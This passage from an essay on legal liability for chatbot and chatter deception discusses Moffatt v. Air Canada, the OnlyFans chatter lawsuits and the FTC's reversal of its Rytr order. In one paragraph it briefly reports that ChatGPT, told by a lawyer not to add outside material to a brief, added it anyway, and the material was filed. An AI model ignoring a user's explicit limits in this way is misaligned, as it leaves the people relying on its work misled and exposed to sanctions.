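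### What Air Canada's chatbot said

Civil courts and tribunals can order compensation without finding that anyone had a guilty mind. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt to travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but a page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the time limit, but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

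Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

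Air Canada's argument would have excused it for its human staff as well. Rivers's answer fits the argument that AI raises no new ethical issue, since he didn't hold the company to a lower standard for using software. But he didn't make companies liable for every chatbot mistake. Moffatt won because the airline had failed to take reasonable care. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and never explained why customers should trust one page over another. A company that could show careful testing might have done better. The case was a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

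Moffatt had several advantages over the man in Leeds. The airline's name was on the website, while a deceived fan may not know that an agency exists, let alone which one. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the false statement, and an employee had admitted that the words were misleading. The loss was simply the difference between two fares.

A federal court in California was similarly strict with lawyers. According to Goldman's *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, the firm representing fans in a lawsuit about chatters hired another lawyer to write its briefs, and she used ChatGPT. She explicitly told it not to add material from outside sources, but it did. She ran out of time to check the result, and the firm didn't check it fully either. The court ordered the firm to pay $10,000 and the lawyer to pay $3,000. The software's error didn't excuse them, because both had a duty to read what they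 filed. The fans' complaints about human chatters have been much harder to win.

### The fans' lawsuits

Brunner and Fry, the two Illinois fans who sued OnlyFans, had no direct proof that they had been writing to chatters. 404 Media reported that Fry joined mainly for friendly conversation and to share photographs of his cooking, and grew suspicious when the messages contradicted each other. One performer had 700,000 fans, more than a single person could write to. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that they had to sue in England because the site's terms of service require it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025).

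Brian Berkey, an ethicist at the Wharton business school, called the case "a paradigm case of a deceptive business practice" in The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England*. But few people will hire English lawyers to recover a few months' subscriptions.

Fans who sued in California got further. The court record, Justia's *Z. et al v. Fenix International Limited et al* (2024), lists five fans as plaintiffs. The defendants are two companies in the OnlyFans group and seven agencies, with no performers or chatters. In April 2025 Judge Fred Slaughter let the Californian plaintiffs stay in his court because sending them to England would have weakened their right to bring a class action. The three plaintiffs from elsewhere lost on that point, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025). In December Slaughter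 dismissed the case but let the fans rewrite their complaint.

He ruled on the new version, *N.Z. v. Fenix*, on 19 May 2026. internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* reports that he permanently dismissed the fraud claims, most of the contract claims, and the claims under RICO, a law written to deal with organised crime. Tushnet's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) explains the reasoning in more detail.

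The fans first had to get past Section 230, a law that protects American websites from liability for what their users post. The judge held that it barred claims that OnlyFans had merely enabled the chatters' messages or failed to police them, but not claims about the company's own promises that fans could message performers directly and build "authentic" connections with them. The claims about those promises then failed for other reasons.

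The offer to "Direct message with this user" appeared on the subscription page but was not part of the contract, because the terms of service state that they are the whole agreement. OnlyFans' terms for performers require them to be individuals and to keep their accounts secure, but fans can't enforce that contract because they are not parties to it. The fraud claim against OnlyFans failed partly because the company had disclosed that third parties might be involved and because the fans had not specified which false statements each of them had seen and relied on.

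The only claim that survived intact was against the agencies under the Video Privacy Protection Act, which forbids video providers to knowingly reveal which videos an identifiable customer has asked for or watched. The fans alleged that the agencies had let chatters see their names, their photographs and the videos they wanted. The strongest legal complaint was therefore about the fans' privacy rather than the chatters' deception. The fans could still revise an unfair competition claim against the agencies and two contract claims against OnlyFans. The judge was deciding whether the allegations were good enough to proceed and did not rule on whether they were true.

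On OnlyFans, several parties can share in a deception. A company spokesperson told Cosmopolitan that agencies do not work on the company's behalf, according to 404 Media. The site's terms treat each purchase as a contract between fan and performer. The performer hires an agency, and the agency hires a chatter abroad. Each of them can tell a fan who complains to take it up with another. Accountability was therefore already weak when people did the typing, and critics of AI chatting shouldn't assume that deceived fans used to get their money back.

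### Fewer witnesses and better records

Replacing chatters with software removes potential witnesses and the traces that a team of people leaves. Fry noticed that the messages he received contradicted each other, probably because different people were writing them. The California fans argued that OnlyFans could have spotted chatters from accounts that had many login sessions in different places. A program that ran on one server and kept a file on each fan would leave fewer such signs. Brunner and Fry could still have worked out from a performer's subscriber count that she couldn't be writing every message herself, but that would show only that somebody or something was helping her.

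The privacy claim may also be harder to bring, because it depends on the agency having revealed a fan's viewing to a person. If only a program reads the chats, an agency could argue that it revealed nothing to anyone. Fans might answer that the software vendor's staff can see the files, but whether a court accepted that would probably depend on who had access. The only claim that survived in California might therefore fail if AI replaced the staff, even though fans would be at least as deceived.

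On the other hand, software can produce much better records. A team leader may tell a chatter over the phone to promise a fan anything he wants, and nobody can prove it later, whereas a program's instructions are in writing. The system can also store its sales target, every message and what each fan bought afterwards. From these logs, a court could count how many men received the invitation to dinner and how much they paid.

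But the agency or its vendor keeps the logs and may delete them. A plaintiff usually can't demand them until the case survives a motion to dismiss. The California fans failed partly because they couldn't say exactly which false statements each of them had relied on, details that logs might have supplied. Better records help victims only if the law requires companies to keep them and to hand them over early enough. The bot-disclosure laws that treat a missing notice as a violation in itself avoid this problem.

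AI also adds suppliers, so more companies can blame each other, and what each one says might be true. Krook notes that an AI agent works under several layers of instruction, from the developer as well as the user. If the software promises dinner in Leeds, the agency can say that the vendor built it that way. The vendor can say that the agency set an aggressive sales target and that the model came from another company. The model's developer can point to a usage policy that the agency and the vendor both ignored.

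The law could make the agency refund the fan's $200, and let it recover the money from its suppliers if they were at fault. This would be simpler than making the fan wait for a court to divide the blame exactly. Krook's proposal to make users liable for well-known risks would have roughly this effect, because the user here is the agency. This seems fair, since the agency chose the software and took the money. It would also give agencies a reason to buy software whose makers accept some of the risk. The arrangement would be just as useful when the chatters are human, since they are often abroad and have little money.

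### Whether toolmakers answer too

Some victims will want to hold the vendor responsible directly. The FTC, which had pursued Ashley Madison, briefly took this approach with Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had a feature that wrote customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC alleged some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month, and that the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones. Rytr settled in December 2024, agreeing to an order that banned it from offering any service that generated reviews. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman.

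The FTC cancelled that order entirely in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Politics played a part, since the commission was following a White House plan to reconsider orders that burdened AI innovation, but it also gave legal reasons in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

The commission accepted the long-standing rule that a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. It listed three situations where courts and the FTC have applied the rule:

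- The company supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on their customers.
- The product is deceptive by its nature and has no legitimate use.
- The company knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to deceive people.

The FTC now found that Rytr's case fit none of these. The tool could also draft reviews for honest customers, and the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Ferguson had warned in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, paper and typewriters.

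Comparing Rytr to a pencil is unfair in one way, because a pencil does not make up a customer's experience. Rytr also had some reason to be suspicious. Twenty thousand reviews in a month is about one every two minutes, day and night, and nobody can try products that fast. But a review can be generated without being published, and the FTC was right that the original complaint had left out publication.

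A vendor of hidden fan-chat software is in a worse position than Rytr under the FTC's reasoning, because it often knows that its customers won't tell fans about the program. If the program writes and sends the lies without a person, the vendor also comes close to supplying the deceptive material itself. The vendor's best defence is that its product has honest uses, such as helping a performer with her own replies or running an AI twin that fans know about. That would defeat a claim that the product is deceptive by nature, but it wouldn't help a vendor that knew a particular client agency was deceiving fans.

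The developer of the underlying model is closer to the pencil maker, but it could lose that defence if it kept supplying the agency after receiving evidence of the deception. The same is true of a platform or a vendor. A fan who complains in writing may therefore achieve something even if he never gets his money back, because the complaint makes it harder for the company to say later that it had no reason to know.
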